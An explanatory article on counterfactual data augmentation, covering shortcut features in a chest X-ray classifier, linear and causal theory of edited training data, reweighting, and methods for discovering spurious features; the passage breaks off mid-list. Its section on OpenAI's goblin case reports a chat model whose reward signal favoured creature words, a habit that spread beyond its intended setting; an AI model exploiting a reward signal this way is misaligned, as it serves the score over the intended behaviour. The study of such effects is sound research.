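# Counterfactual data augmentation: retraining a model after a new feature is discovered

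## What is counterfactual data augmentation, and when is it used?

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) is a method for correcting a machine-learning model by changing its training data. Models often pick up on a property of their inputs that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not in real use. When developers discover such a property, they can make altered copies of the training examples in which it no longer predicts the answer, and train the model on the result. Researchers first used the method on text and now also apply it to images and to the human preference data used to train chat models.

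Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, built a chest X-ray classifier with the kind of fault that CDA addresses. They used 433 images from PadChest, a public collection of chest radiographs, to train an image network to tell patients with an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) from patients with normal scans. In frontal chest images, the X-ray beam enters through either the patient's back (a posteroanterior, or PA, view) or the front (an anteroposterior, or AP, view). Every training image of an enlarged heart was an AP view, and every normal one was a PA view. The classifier scored 97.9% on 48 validation images with the same link between disease and view, but 39.6% on test images that broke the link.

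| Diagnosis and view | Training images | Test images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, AP | 143 | 29 | 100.0% |
| Normal, PA | 132 | 28 | 96.4% |
| Enlarged heart, PA | 0 | 25 | 40.0% |
| Normal, AP | 0 | 28 | 39.3% |

Zhang and colleagues created the perfect link by selecting samples, without altering any pixels or diagnoses, and they do not claim that the link is perfect across PadChest as a whole. The numbers are also small, as 39.6% is 21 correct answers out of 53.

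A weaker link between the view and recorded abnormalities also appears in ordinary hospital data. In *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, Yayan (2026) analysed 112,104 frontal radiographs from a large American collection. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of a recorded enlarged heart were 1.19 times as high in AP views as in PA views, and the odds of consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) were 3.27 times as high. This is partly because hospitals mostly use the AP view for patients who are immobile or critically ill. A model that recognised the view would therefore gain some accuracy on ordinary hospital data too, though far less than on the constructed set.

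### Features, labels and reliance

The label is the right answer attached to an example, here the diagnosis. A feature is any property of the input that might help to predict the label, such as the width of the heart, the view, or a hospital's marker in the corner of the image. A core feature's relation to the label holds both in training and in use. A spurious feature also predicts the label in the training data, but its relation to the label can change in use. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) makes this distinction based on whether the joint distribution of feature and label stays the same at test time.

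Others define spurious features by cause and effect. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) defines a feature as spurious if intervening on it would not change which label applies. The two definitions agree about the X-ray view, but they can disagree about other features. In *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) give the example of the word "boring", which might count more heavily against a book than against a kitchen appliance. Its relation to the label shifts between the two kinds of review, but they do not call it spurious because it bears directly on what the reviewer thought.

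On either definition, the training data alone may not be enough to tell which features matter. In the PadChest training set, view and diagnosis coincide in all 275 images, so no statistic computed from those images could show that the heart matters and the view does not. Judging that requires some knowledge of medicine and of where the classifier will be used.

The harm occurs when the data a model is used on differ from its training data. Feder and colleagues describe a classifier that detects a diagnosis in patient records pooled from several hospitals. The hospitals differ in how common the condition is and in how their staff write, so formatting and boilerplate text help predict the diagnosis across the pool. At a new hospital these features are useless, and accuracy drops. Testing on a validation set from the original hospitals does not reveal the problem, for the same reason that the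 97.9% figure did not reveal it in the PadChest case.

A model's reliance on a feature is how much its output changes when that feature changes and everything else stays fixed. The PadChest figures are only indirect evidence of reliance, because the test images that break the link show different patients from those that keep it. A classifier that used only the view, and always identified it correctly, would have got all 53 of the link-breaking images wrong. One that ignored the view should have done about equally well on both halves of the test. The actual score lies between these two results, which suggests that the view usually outweighed whatever the classifier had learned about hearts.

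A second experiment by Zhang and colleagues measures reliance more directly. They stamped a small patch on the car pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and continued training a classifier on the altered dataset. Then they showed it pictures of things other than cars, each with and without the patch. The patch changed 33.5% of its predictions, compared with 1.2% for a matched model that had never trained on patched cars.

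### Two kinds of edit

Each patched photograph in that test is a counterfactual example, meaning a version of an existing example in which someone has changed a chosen feature and everything else should stay the same. Such examples can be used for testing, as here, or for training. The two ways to make them differ in what happens to the label.

A label-preserving edit changes the spurious feature and keeps the label. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, worked on systems that decide which words in a text refer to the same person. In "The doctor ran because he is late", the pronoun refers to the doctor. Change "he" to "she" and it still does, so the right answer is the same for both sentences. Lu and colleagues write the edit as a function $c$ applied to the input $x$ of every example $(x, y)$ in a data set $D$, where $y$ is the label. The augmented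 data set is then

$$D \cup \{(c(x), y) : (x, y) \in D\}.$$

The originals stay in, each gains an altered partner, and $y$ is untouched.

A label-changing edit changes a core feature, so the correct label changes too. Joshi and He take their example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The second, "The two children near the lady are eating something", follows from it. Changing "eating" to "drinking" makes the second sentence contradict the first. Both versions mention the lady and the number of children, but their labels differ, so those words don't help predict the label within the pair.

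Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) adds counterfactual examples to the training data, or replaces the originals with them, so that a feature stops predicting the label. The name comes from Lu and colleagues, who added gender-swapped copies of texts to break the association between occupations and gender. A year later, Kaushik and colleagues hired crowd workers to turn negative film reviews positive, or the reverse, with as few changes as possible. Although the two lines of work share a vocabulary, Lu and colleagues changed what the model should ignore, while Kaushik and colleagues changed what it should use.

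### What a developer can do about a discovered feature

CDA has several alternatives. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, divide them into those that change the data and those that change the model, for instance by adding a penalty that reduces information about the spurious feature in the part of the network that makes the diagnosis. They got their best results by combining the two. A developer who wants to keep the ordinary training objective has roughly four options: drop the affected data, reweight the data, fine-tune on new data, or revise the data and retrain.

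Dropping data requires a way of telling which examples to drop, and it also discards whatever other information those examples held. It can still work surprisingly well. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) used Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Ordinary training on a chosen 10% of the pictures raised accuracy by 11.33% on the combination of bird and background where accuracy was lowest. Choosing the 10% was hard because their method had no background labels, and the usual scores for how difficult an example is depended largely on the background. They had to train two extra networks to score bird and background separately.

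The examples also have to be dropped before training. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tested methods that delete examples from an already trained network without retraining it from scratch, and the spurious correlation remained.

Reweighting gives more weight to existing examples in which the spurious feature and the label disagree. It needs no new data and little more than another training run. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that balancing the groups, either with weights or by leaving out surplus examples, matched the specialised methods of the time. It was also faster to train and added no settings to tune. They found that knowing which group an example belongs to mattered more for choosing between finished models than for training them.

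Reweighting requires overlap, meaning that the data must contain every combination of the features the developer wants to tell apart. The PadChest training set contains no enlarged hearts in PA views and no normal scans in AP views, so the developer has no examples of these combinations to give more weight to. Dropping data also fails, because removing the AP views would remove every enlarged heart.

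Fine-tuning means continuing to train the existing model, or part of it, on new data. It takes little compute and a modest set of examples in which the feature doesn't match its usual label. Its results vary a good deal. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) fine-tuned only the last layer of several biased image classifiers, in most cases on 32 images divided equally among the four combinations of label and spurious feature. For a classifier that judged smiles partly by a watermark, accuracy averaged over the four groups rose from 51.3% to 57.5%. On a task with images of ovarian follicles, fine-tuning on 372 balanced images raised it from 72.5% to 82.7%. Delzer and Bender had to take the balanced images from the original training data, and they think this limited the results.

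The last option is to revise the data and retrain from the original starting point, either random weights or a model that never saw the faulty data. This is CDA in its full form, and it is usually the most expensive of the four options because it requires a way of making the edits, some check that the labels are still right, and a complete training run. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 for each rewritten text, and a film review took about five minutes to rewrite. The whole study produced several thousand edited texts and cost $10,778.14.

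Software can make the edits instead, but this takes a lot of computing. In Delzer and Bender's comparison, a method that generates counterfactual images needed more computing than any other they tried. It also had the highest average group accuracy in six of nine cases, without needing to know the group of any training image, although it brought no gain on one set of tissue images. A second model, trained on balanced data, judged the generated images in place of a human expert. The method then fine-tuned only the last layer, so the result supports using edited data more than it supports retraining.

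A developer can either retrain or fine-tune a model on counterfactual examples. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on correctly labeled pictures of things other than cars, with the patch added, and on clean pictures of cars. This reduced the share of predictions that the patch could change from 33.5% to about 10%, still well above the 1.2% for the model that had never trained on patched cars. Fine-tuning on the same pictures without the patch reduced the share by much less.

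CDA makes most sense when the data have little or no overlap and the missing combinations of feature and label are easier to make than to collect. If the data already contain many examples in which the feature and the label disagree, the findings of Idrissi and colleagues are a good reason to try reweighting first.

In the PadChest set, giving each of the 275 training images a counterpart in the other view, with the same diagnosis, would leave both views with 143 enlarged hearts and 132 normal ones, so the view would no longer predict the diagnosis. But the counterparts are hard to make because the view and the apparent size of the heart are entangled. Two features are entangled when one cannot be varied, represented or judged separately from the other. According to *Radiological Cardiothoracic Ratio in Evidence-Based Medicine*, the heart lies towards the front of the chest and so looks wider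 in AP images, where the beam comes from the front, and the shorter distance between X-ray source and detector enlarges its outline further. An edit that turned an AP image into a PA image would therefore have to shrink the heart by the right amount, and the diagnosis depends on the heart's width.

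## Why does changing the training data change which features a model uses?

Training adjusts a model until its predictions fit the labels in the data as closely as possible. Any feature that improves the fit gets some weight, and training does not distinguish a core feature from a spurious one that predicts the label equally well. Editing the data changes how much each feature improves the fit. Joshi and He show this in a linear model small enough to solve by hand.

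### A linear model with two features

The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each example has a core feature $x_r$ and a spurious feature $x_s$, and for a given label both follow normal distributions:

$$x_r \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_r, \sigma_r^2), \qquad x_s \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_s, \sigma_s^2).$$

The core feature has mean $\mu_r$ among positive examples and $-\mu_r$ among negative ones, with variance $\sigma_r^2$ within each group. The spurious feature likewise has means $\mu_s$ and $-\mu_s$, with variance $\sigma_s^2$. The two features play identical roles in the training data, but $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ may change when the model is used.

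The model predicts $y$ with a weighted sum $w_r x_r + w_s x_s$. Least squares picks the weights that make the average squared error smallest, and these solve

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,x)\,w = \mathrm{Cov}(x,y),$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(x,x)$ holds the variances and covariances of the features and $\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)$ holds each feature's covariance with the label.

Now set $\mu_r$, $\mu_s$, $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_s$ all to 1. Each feature has a total variance of 2, of which 1 is random variation and 1 comes from the label moving the average between $-1$ and $+1$. The features have a covariance of 1 with each other, because the label moves them together, and a covariance of 1 with the label. So

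$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} w_r \\ w_s \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (w_r, w_s) = \left(\tfrac13, \tfrac13\right).$$

Using both the core and spurious features improves accuracy on the training data, since two noisy measurements are better than one. If the sign of their weighted sum decides the class, the model gets 92% of training examples right, compared with 84% for the core feature alone. But if the spurious feature's relation to the label reverses when the model is deployed, the two features cancel out and accuracy drops to 50%.

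A label-preserving edit subtracts $2y$ from the spurious feature, so that its average becomes $-y$, and leaves $x_r$ and $y$ alone. If a share $p$ of the data consists of such counterfactuals, the covariance of $x_s$ with the label, and with the core feature, falls from 1 to $m = 1 - 2p$. The variances stay at 2, and the solution becomes

$$w_r = \frac{2 - m^2}{4 - m^2}, \qquad w_s = \frac{m}{4 - m^2}.$$

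| Share of counterfactuals | Core weight | Spurious weight | Accuracy, original link | Accuracy, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 92% | 50% |
| 1/4 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 89% | 75% |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 3/4 | 0.47 | −0.13 | 75% | 89% |

When counterfactuals make up half of the training data, the spurious feature no longer predicts the label, and its weight is zero. Accuracy on data like the original training set falls by eight points, because the spurious feature does help predict the label there. When counterfactuals make up more than half, the feature predicts the label with the opposite sign, and the model gives it a negative weight. Replacing every original with its counterfactual would give weights of $(1/3, -1/3)$, which is no improvement. Lu and colleagues kept each original text and added one gender-swapped copy, so counterfactuals made up half of their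 data.

Joshi and He analyse label-changing edits, which subtract $2y$ from the core feature, change the label from $y$ to $-y$, and leave the spurious feature unchanged. In an edited example, the core feature agrees with the new label while the spurious feature still matches the old one. Label-preserving edits produce the same mismatch, and in this model the two kinds of edited example have the same distribution. With one counterfactual per original, the weights are therefore $(1/2, 0)$ again.

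Joshi and He prove the result for any number of features, provided that the edits change all the core features. Least squares would treat a core feature that the edits missed like a spurious one. Edits that accidentally change other features would also affect the weights.

### Noise, and the words that editors change

In Joshi and He's model the label causes the features, as when a reviewer's opinion shapes the review. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, also look at the opposite case, in which the core feature causes the label. A hidden variable $z$ affects both features, and only the core feature $x_1$ affects $y$:

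$$x_1 = z + u_1, \qquad x_2 = z + u_2, \qquad y = x_1 + u_y.$$

The $u$ terms are independent noise. The coefficients can take any value in the paper, but are 1 here for simplicity. Least squares now gives the spurious feature $x_2$ no weight, because it doesn't improve the prediction once $x_1$ is known.

That changes if the model gets only a noisy measurement of $x_1$. With measurement noise of variance $s$ and unit variances elsewhere, the weights are $3/(3+2s)$ on the core feature and $s/(3+2s)$ on the spurious one. At $s = 1$ they are 0.6 and 0.2. The spurious feature now helps because it carries information about $z$, and therefore about the true value of $x_1$. Also adding noise of variance 1 to the spurious feature shifts the weights back toward the core feature, to 0.625 and 0.125.

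Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network's imperfect internal representation of text has an effect similar to measurement noise, though they admit that the analogy is speculative. On this view, an editor who rewrites a review to reverse its sentiment sets $x_1$ independently of $z$. This removes the connection between $x_2$ and the label, so $x_2$ gets no weight even if $x_1$ is measured poorly.

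If the analogy holds and the words that editors changed act like core features, replacing them with random words in the training data should push a classifier towards spurious features, and the damage should be worst on other kinds of text. Replacing the remaining words should do the reverse. To test this, they trained classifiers on 1,700 film reviews and evaluated them on film reviews and on Yelp reviews of businesses. One classifier was a support vector machine (SVM), an older and simpler method, and another was BERT, a pretrained language model.

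| Classifier | Words replaced in training | Change on film reviews (points) | Change on Yelp reviews (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Edited words | about −11 | −28.7 |
| SVM | All other words | about −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT | Edited words | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| BERT | All other words | −16.1 | −13.6 |

Which words are lost to noise hardly matters on film reviews but matters a great deal on Yelp, even though the edited words are a minority of each review. The stronger prediction, that noise on the spurious features would improve accuracy elsewhere, held for the SVM but not for BERT. The pattern also disappeared when Kaushik and colleagues chose the words with automatic methods that rate how much a classifier attends to each word or how strongly each word influences its output. This is unsurprising if the classifier already relied partly on spurious words.

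### Edits as interventions

The linear models explain the mechanism, but real classifiers are not linear. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general account of label-preserving edits. Its main example is a classifier that reads clinical notes. Hospitals direct patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so a caregiver's writing style is correlated with the diagnosis.

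Let $Y$ be the condition, $C$ the caregiver, $X$ the note, and $X^*$ everything in the note that bears on the condition and does not depend on style. Feder and colleagues assume that three things stay the same in every possible distribution: how common each condition is, how it shows up in $X^*$, and how each caregiver turns $X^*$ into a note. Only the link between $Y$ and $C$ may change. In one of these distributions, $P_\perp$, $Y$ and $C$ are not linked, and every caregiver is equally likely to write any note.

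They prove that the best classifier for $P_\perp$ has the same error rate under every possible link between condition and caregiver. It uses only $X^*$, and changing who writes the notes does not change how $X^*$ relates to $Y$. No other classifier has a lower worst-case error, because it would need a lower error on $P_\perp$, where this one is already the best. The proof requires that $X^*$ can be recovered exactly from the note.

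A hospital cannot collect data from $P_\perp$, but edited data can imitate it. Suppose each of $N$ notes existed in $K$ versions, one by each caregiver, all with the original diagnosis. Training would then minimise

$$\hat{R}_{\text{aug}}(h) = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \ell\big(h(\hat{x}_i(c)),\, y_i\big),$$

where $h$ is the classifier, $\hat{x}_i(c)$ is note $i$ as caregiver $c$ would have written it, and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. If the versions are exact, the expected value of this quantity equals the loss on $P_\perp$. In causal terms, the edits simulate an intervention that assigns caregivers without regard to the diagnosis. With two caregivers this is the row of the first table in which half the data are counterfactuals.

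The same explanation applies to label-changing edits. *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (2023) proves that intervening on the core feature, on the features confounded with it, or on both makes them statistically independent.

In practice, estimating what another caregiver would have written requires further assumptions. Suppose one doctor mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it. A language model that imitates this doctor's notes may treat the readings as part of the style and invent them for other patients. Feder and colleagues therefore also use records such as medications, laboratory results and vital signs. They assume that among patients with the same records, the choice of caregiver is unrelated to what each caregiver's note would have contained. They also need enough such patients for each caregiver.

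For the clinical notes, they also assume a constant effect, meaning that the change from a patient's earlier progress note to the discharge summary depends only on the caregiver and those records. They look for a similar patient who had the same caregiver at first and a different one at discharge. They represent the notes as vectors, take the difference between that patient's two notes, and add it to the first patient's progress note. The result stands in for the summary that the other caregiver would have written.

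The matched patients must share a diagnosis, so the method needs some overlap between diagnosis and caregiver. It could not have produced the images missing from the PadChest set, which can only be made with knowledge from outside the training set.

### Imperfect counterfactuals and the case for reweighting

Estimated counterfactuals will contain errors, and Feder and colleagues bound the harm these can do. For a classifier $h$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

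$$R_{P_\perp}(h) \le \hat{R}_{\text{aug}}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} d_1\big(\hat{P}_c, P_c\big) + \lambda_{\text{aug}}.$$

The left side is the error rate on $P_\perp$, and the first term on the right is the error rate on the augmented training set. The square root accounts for the limited number of examples. For each caregiver $c$, $\hat{P}_c$ is the distribution of the generated notes, and $P_c$ is the distribution of the notes that caregiver would really have written. The distance $d_1$ is the largest difference between the probabilities these two distributions give to the same event. The last term, $\lambda_{\text{aug}}$, is the extra error on $P_\perp$ from using the best classifier for the augmented data instead of the best one for $P_\perp$. It is zero when the counterfactuals are exact, although the bound proved in the paper's appendix has a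 larger $\lambda_{\text{aug}}$ that can be nonzero even then.

More training examples shrink the square root but not the distance term, so bad edits can be worse than none. Kaushik and colleagues found this when they used four automatic systems to reverse the sentiment of film reviews. An SVM trained on the originals plus these rewrites scored between 67.8% and 81.3% on Yelp reviews, depending on the system, compared with 81.9% for the same number of unedited reviews and 85.6% for human edits.

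Reweighting avoids this error. It gives each example the weight $P(y)P(c)/P(y,c)$, which is high for combinations of label and attribute that are rarer than they would be by chance. With unlimited data and full overlap, it leads to the same best classifier. With limited data, it performs worse because a few rare examples receive most of the weight. Feder and colleagues' bound for reweighting contains an extra factor that grows with the dependence between label and attribute, and the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion.

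The average squared weight, a rough measure of the problem, increases as mismatches between label and caregiver become rarer. Suppose there are two equally common labels and two equally common caregivers. If label and caregiver match in 90% of notes, each mismatched note has a weight of 5 and the average squared weight is 2.8. If they match in 99%, each mismatched note has a weight of 50 and the average squared weight is about 25.

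Comparing two upper bounds does not prove that CDA needs less data, so Feder and colleagues also ran simulations. They deliberately made the counterfactuals imperfect by moving the spurious feature only about 20% or 30% of the way to its new value. When the spurious correlation was strong, accuracy with these edits levelled off as the training set grew, while reweighting kept improving and eventually overtook the 20% version. The best accuracy was 84.9%, from the 30% version with 1,999 examples, compared with 93.4% for a classifier that used only the core features.

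A result on chest X-rays also supports using counterfactuals when the link between feature and label is strong. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) compares adding counterfactual images, in which the view is switched, with duplicating images that have rare combinations of view and effusion (fluid around the lungs). Only the counterfactuals kept reliance on the view near its unbiased level at every strength of bias. Under the strongest bias, switching the view changed the prediction 59.3% of the time without counterfactuals and 11.5% of the time with them.

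Feder and colleagues trained their clinical models on MIMIC-III, a collection of notes from one Boston hospital, and tested them on notes from elsewhere. Their augmentation improved the recognition of medical conditions, raising precision (the share of detections that were right) by more than 7 points and recall (the share of true cases found) by more than 8. It helped less with finding personal details left in anonymised notes. They also built a set of restaurant reviews in which mentioning the food had a 0.72 correlation with the rating in the training data but not in the test data.

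| Training method | Personal details, other hospitals (F1) | Restaurant ratings, link broken (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 66.92 | 64% |
| Reweighting | 70.02 | 68% |
| Language-model rewrites without matching | 66.52 | 62% |
| Causally guided counterfactuals | 71.88 | 75% |

F1 combines precision and recall in one score. The third row rules out the possibility that any extra text would have helped. The restaurant result is a cleaner test of the theory, because hospitals differ in many ways besides who writes the notes.

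### What a model gains by ignoring a feature

Feder and colleagues' guarantee applies when the label causes the text. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, ask what happens when the text causes the label. They call a predictor $f$ counterfactually invariant to an attribute $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for all values $z$ and $z'$, where $X(z)$ is the input as it would have been with $Z$ set to $z$. In other words, the model has no reliance on $Z$ at all.

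A film's star rating is a label that causes the text, because the reviewer forms an opinion before writing. The text causes the label when the label is a review's count of "helpful" votes, because readers vote after reading. For film ratings, Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor on the training data remains the best invariant predictor after the link between $Z$ and the label changes, as long as the overall mix of labels stays the same.

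The helpfulness-vote case requires further conditions. The link between $Z$ and the label must be purely spurious, meaning that the parts of the text unaffected by $Z$ are enough to predict the label once the non-causal association is gone. The link must also come from either the way the data were selected or a hidden common cause, but not both. If there is a common cause, its effect must add to that of the core features. Otherwise the relationship between the core features and the label could change in each new setting, which no training set could prepare a model for.

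Invariance also discards useful information when $Z$ affects the label through some other property of the text. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. A predictor that is invariant to sentiment has to ignore the extra detail that enthusiasm produces, even if that detail is useful in every setting. Veitch and colleagues show that the invariant predictor performs best in the worst case if $Z$ does not affect the label through the text, the earlier conditions hold, and the data have overlap.

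The causal direction matters for training too. Veitch and colleagues had no counterfactual examples to train on, so they penalised predictions whose distribution differed between values of $Z$. When the label causes the text, an invariant model's predictions are independent of $Z$ among examples with the same label. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) derives, for data pooled from several sources, that the error rate then depends only on how often the model errs on each label and how common each label is. When the text causes the label, and the label and $Z$ are linked by a common cause, the predictions should be independent of $Z$ overall. A developer who penalises the wrong kind of dependence can make the model worse.

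In an experiment on Amazon reviews, a classifier was trained to predict whether a product had a "Clothing" tag, a label that affects the text, without relying on the review's sentiment. Penalising overall differences between its predictions for positive and negative reviews made it more sensitive to swapped positive and negative adjectives, while penalising those differences only among reviews with the same label made it less sensitive.

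With counterfactual examples, the developer doesn't have to make this choice, because the examples show the model which changes should not affect its output. They do not change how much invariance helps on new data. In the PadChest case, the disease and the view both affect the image, so the more favourable result applies. However, an invariant classifier could use the heart's apparent width only after correcting it for the view.

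## How is a new feature discovered, and how is a model's reliance on it measured?

A developer can edit a feature only after someone has identified it. Ordinary validation rarely helps identify one, as the PadChest case showed. More often, people notice odd behaviour while using the model and have to trace it back to the training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such search from start to finish.

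### The goblin case

In November 2025, after the release of the language model GPT-5.1, ChatGPT users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began investigating the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked OpenAI to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words mostly appeared in harmless metaphors, and the company did not find the increases especially alarming.

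The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated in responses that used "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its instructions were to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. If the model had picked up an internet fashion, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

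The instructions explained part of this, but the increase from one model to the next suggested that training was amplifying the habit. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses to a task, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the responses with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Here the score serves as the label, and the creature word is a feature that predicts it.

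The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it does not measure the size of the advantage. Responses with goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and playfulness is what the signal was supposed to reward. Scoring the same response again with the goblin replaced by a plainer image would separate the effect of the goblin from the effect of that other playfulness.

The company had applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI attributes the spread to transfer between settings, which can be reinforced when the model's own outputs are reused for training. Some rewarded responses contain the word, so the model produces it more often, and some of the responses it then produces become examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given responses. A search of the fine-tuning data for the next model,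 GPT-5.5, found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

A controlled experiment supports the idea that such habits can spread. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small language models on responses that always contained the word "Goblin". Each training run used one of 15 system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. They then counted how often the word appeared under other system prompts, and repeated the experiment with three other habits, for 120 fine-tuned models in all. The goblin habit spread widely when the model learned it under "You are a helpful assistant", but mostly stayed confined to the training prompt when the model learned it under some other prompts. Habits spread less when the training prompt put the model in an internal state further from its default,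 with an average correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit by imitation instead of by reward, so they did not reproduce OpenAI's case exactly.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal, and filtered training data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these words.

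This was filtering, whereas counterfactual data augmentation would have kept each response and its score and replaced only the creature with some other image.

### Reports and output statistics

The goblin investigation began with complaints and a word count, which people outside a company can produce too. *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named 'Elias Thorne'?* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that a software engineer, Daniel May, noticed the name recurring in chatbots' stories. Researchers at Cornell University then examined about 20,000 stories that several models had written from five prompts. Words from a list of 11, including "lighthouse", "clockmaker" and "Elias", appeared in 88% of them. The researchers suggested that safety training might be responsible. Outsiders can't easily confirm this, whereas OpenAI could search its own reward signals and training data.

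For a classifier, the more useful statistic is how often it makes the errors that relying on a suspected feature would cause. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a screening test for text classifiers that uses examples in which a cue is present but the correct label differs from the one that usually accompanies the cue. If the classifier relies on the cue, it should predict the usual label more often on these examples than it does when the cue is absent. The test checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

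In the PadChest test images, for example, the classifier labeled 17 of the 28 normal AP scans as enlarged hearts, but only 1 of the 28 normal PA scans. The difference is about 4.6 standard errors, too large to plausibly be chance. However, *UNMASK* applies the test to training data, which would not work for PadChest because its training set has no overlap. Even a clear result can mislead if the cue tends to appear with another feature that the classifier is actually using, so the screening only selects candidates for counterfactual testing.

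### Automated investigators that edit prompts

Software can now do much of the noticing and testing. In *Would this change your answer?*, an Anthropic Fellows Program project, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built CHIVE, a system that looks for unexpected behaviour in a language model and runs experiments to explain it.

CHIVE first collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most of them taken from real chatbot conversations. A second language model, the investigator, reads the responses and flags behaviour that seems odd and occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single response, and this question stays fixed so that later measurements are comparable. The investigator then edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses, and checks how often the behaviour still occurs. It runs roughly 10 to 15 of these experiments,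 including some meant to rule out rival explanations. Finally, a separate judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B was explaining a short program containing this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

Gemma gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9. The correct range is 2 to 11, because the function adds 2 to a whole number from 0 to 9. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters to `a` and `b` and left the rest of the code unchanged, only 1 of 30 responses contained the mistake. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also caused it, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Gemma had relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

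An investigation of this quality cost about $1.90 in fees for the investigating and judging models. Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured effects of the edits and do not treat the written explanations as established, because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Some edits changed more than one thing, and others did not have the same effect when a second agent made them from a description. Filtering for each problem removed about 10% of the test items.

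With its 30% threshold, CHIVE would miss a verbal habit that appears in only a few percent of responses. CHIVE also looks for causes in the prompt, not in the training data. In the goblin case, it might have shown that the Nerdy instructions increased mentions of goblins, but finding the reward signal would still have required searching the training records.

### Finding concepts inside the model

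Word counts and prompt edits both examine behaviour a model already has. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) instead search preference data for concepts that a model is likely to pick up, before training the model on that data. Each example in the data consists of a prompt, a chosen (preferred) response and a rejected one.

They describe the responses using a sparse autoencoder. As a language model reads a text, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, $h$. The individual numbers seldom correspond to anything recognisable. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that learns a large set of directions $d_g$ and approximates the list as

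$$h \approx b + \sum_g a_g d_g,$$

where $b$ is a constant and only a few of the activations $a_g$ differ from zero for any one token. Because so few units can be active at once, each tends to specialise, for example in religious texts or in refusals. People or language models can then name a unit by reading the passages that activate it. One unit is often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so Bhalla and colleagues group units that tend to be active together and treat each group as a concept.

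The test then looks for concepts that the preference labels favour in particular parts of the data.

1. For each example $i$ and each unit $g$, measure how often the unit is active in the chosen response ($c_{i,g}$) and in the rejected response ($r_{i,g}$).
2. Add $c_{i,g}$ and $r_{i,g}$ over the units of each concept, and group examples with similar totals. This sorts the examples by subject without using the information about which response people preferred. Otherwise the groups would have the preferences built into them, and finding a preference inside a group would mean little.
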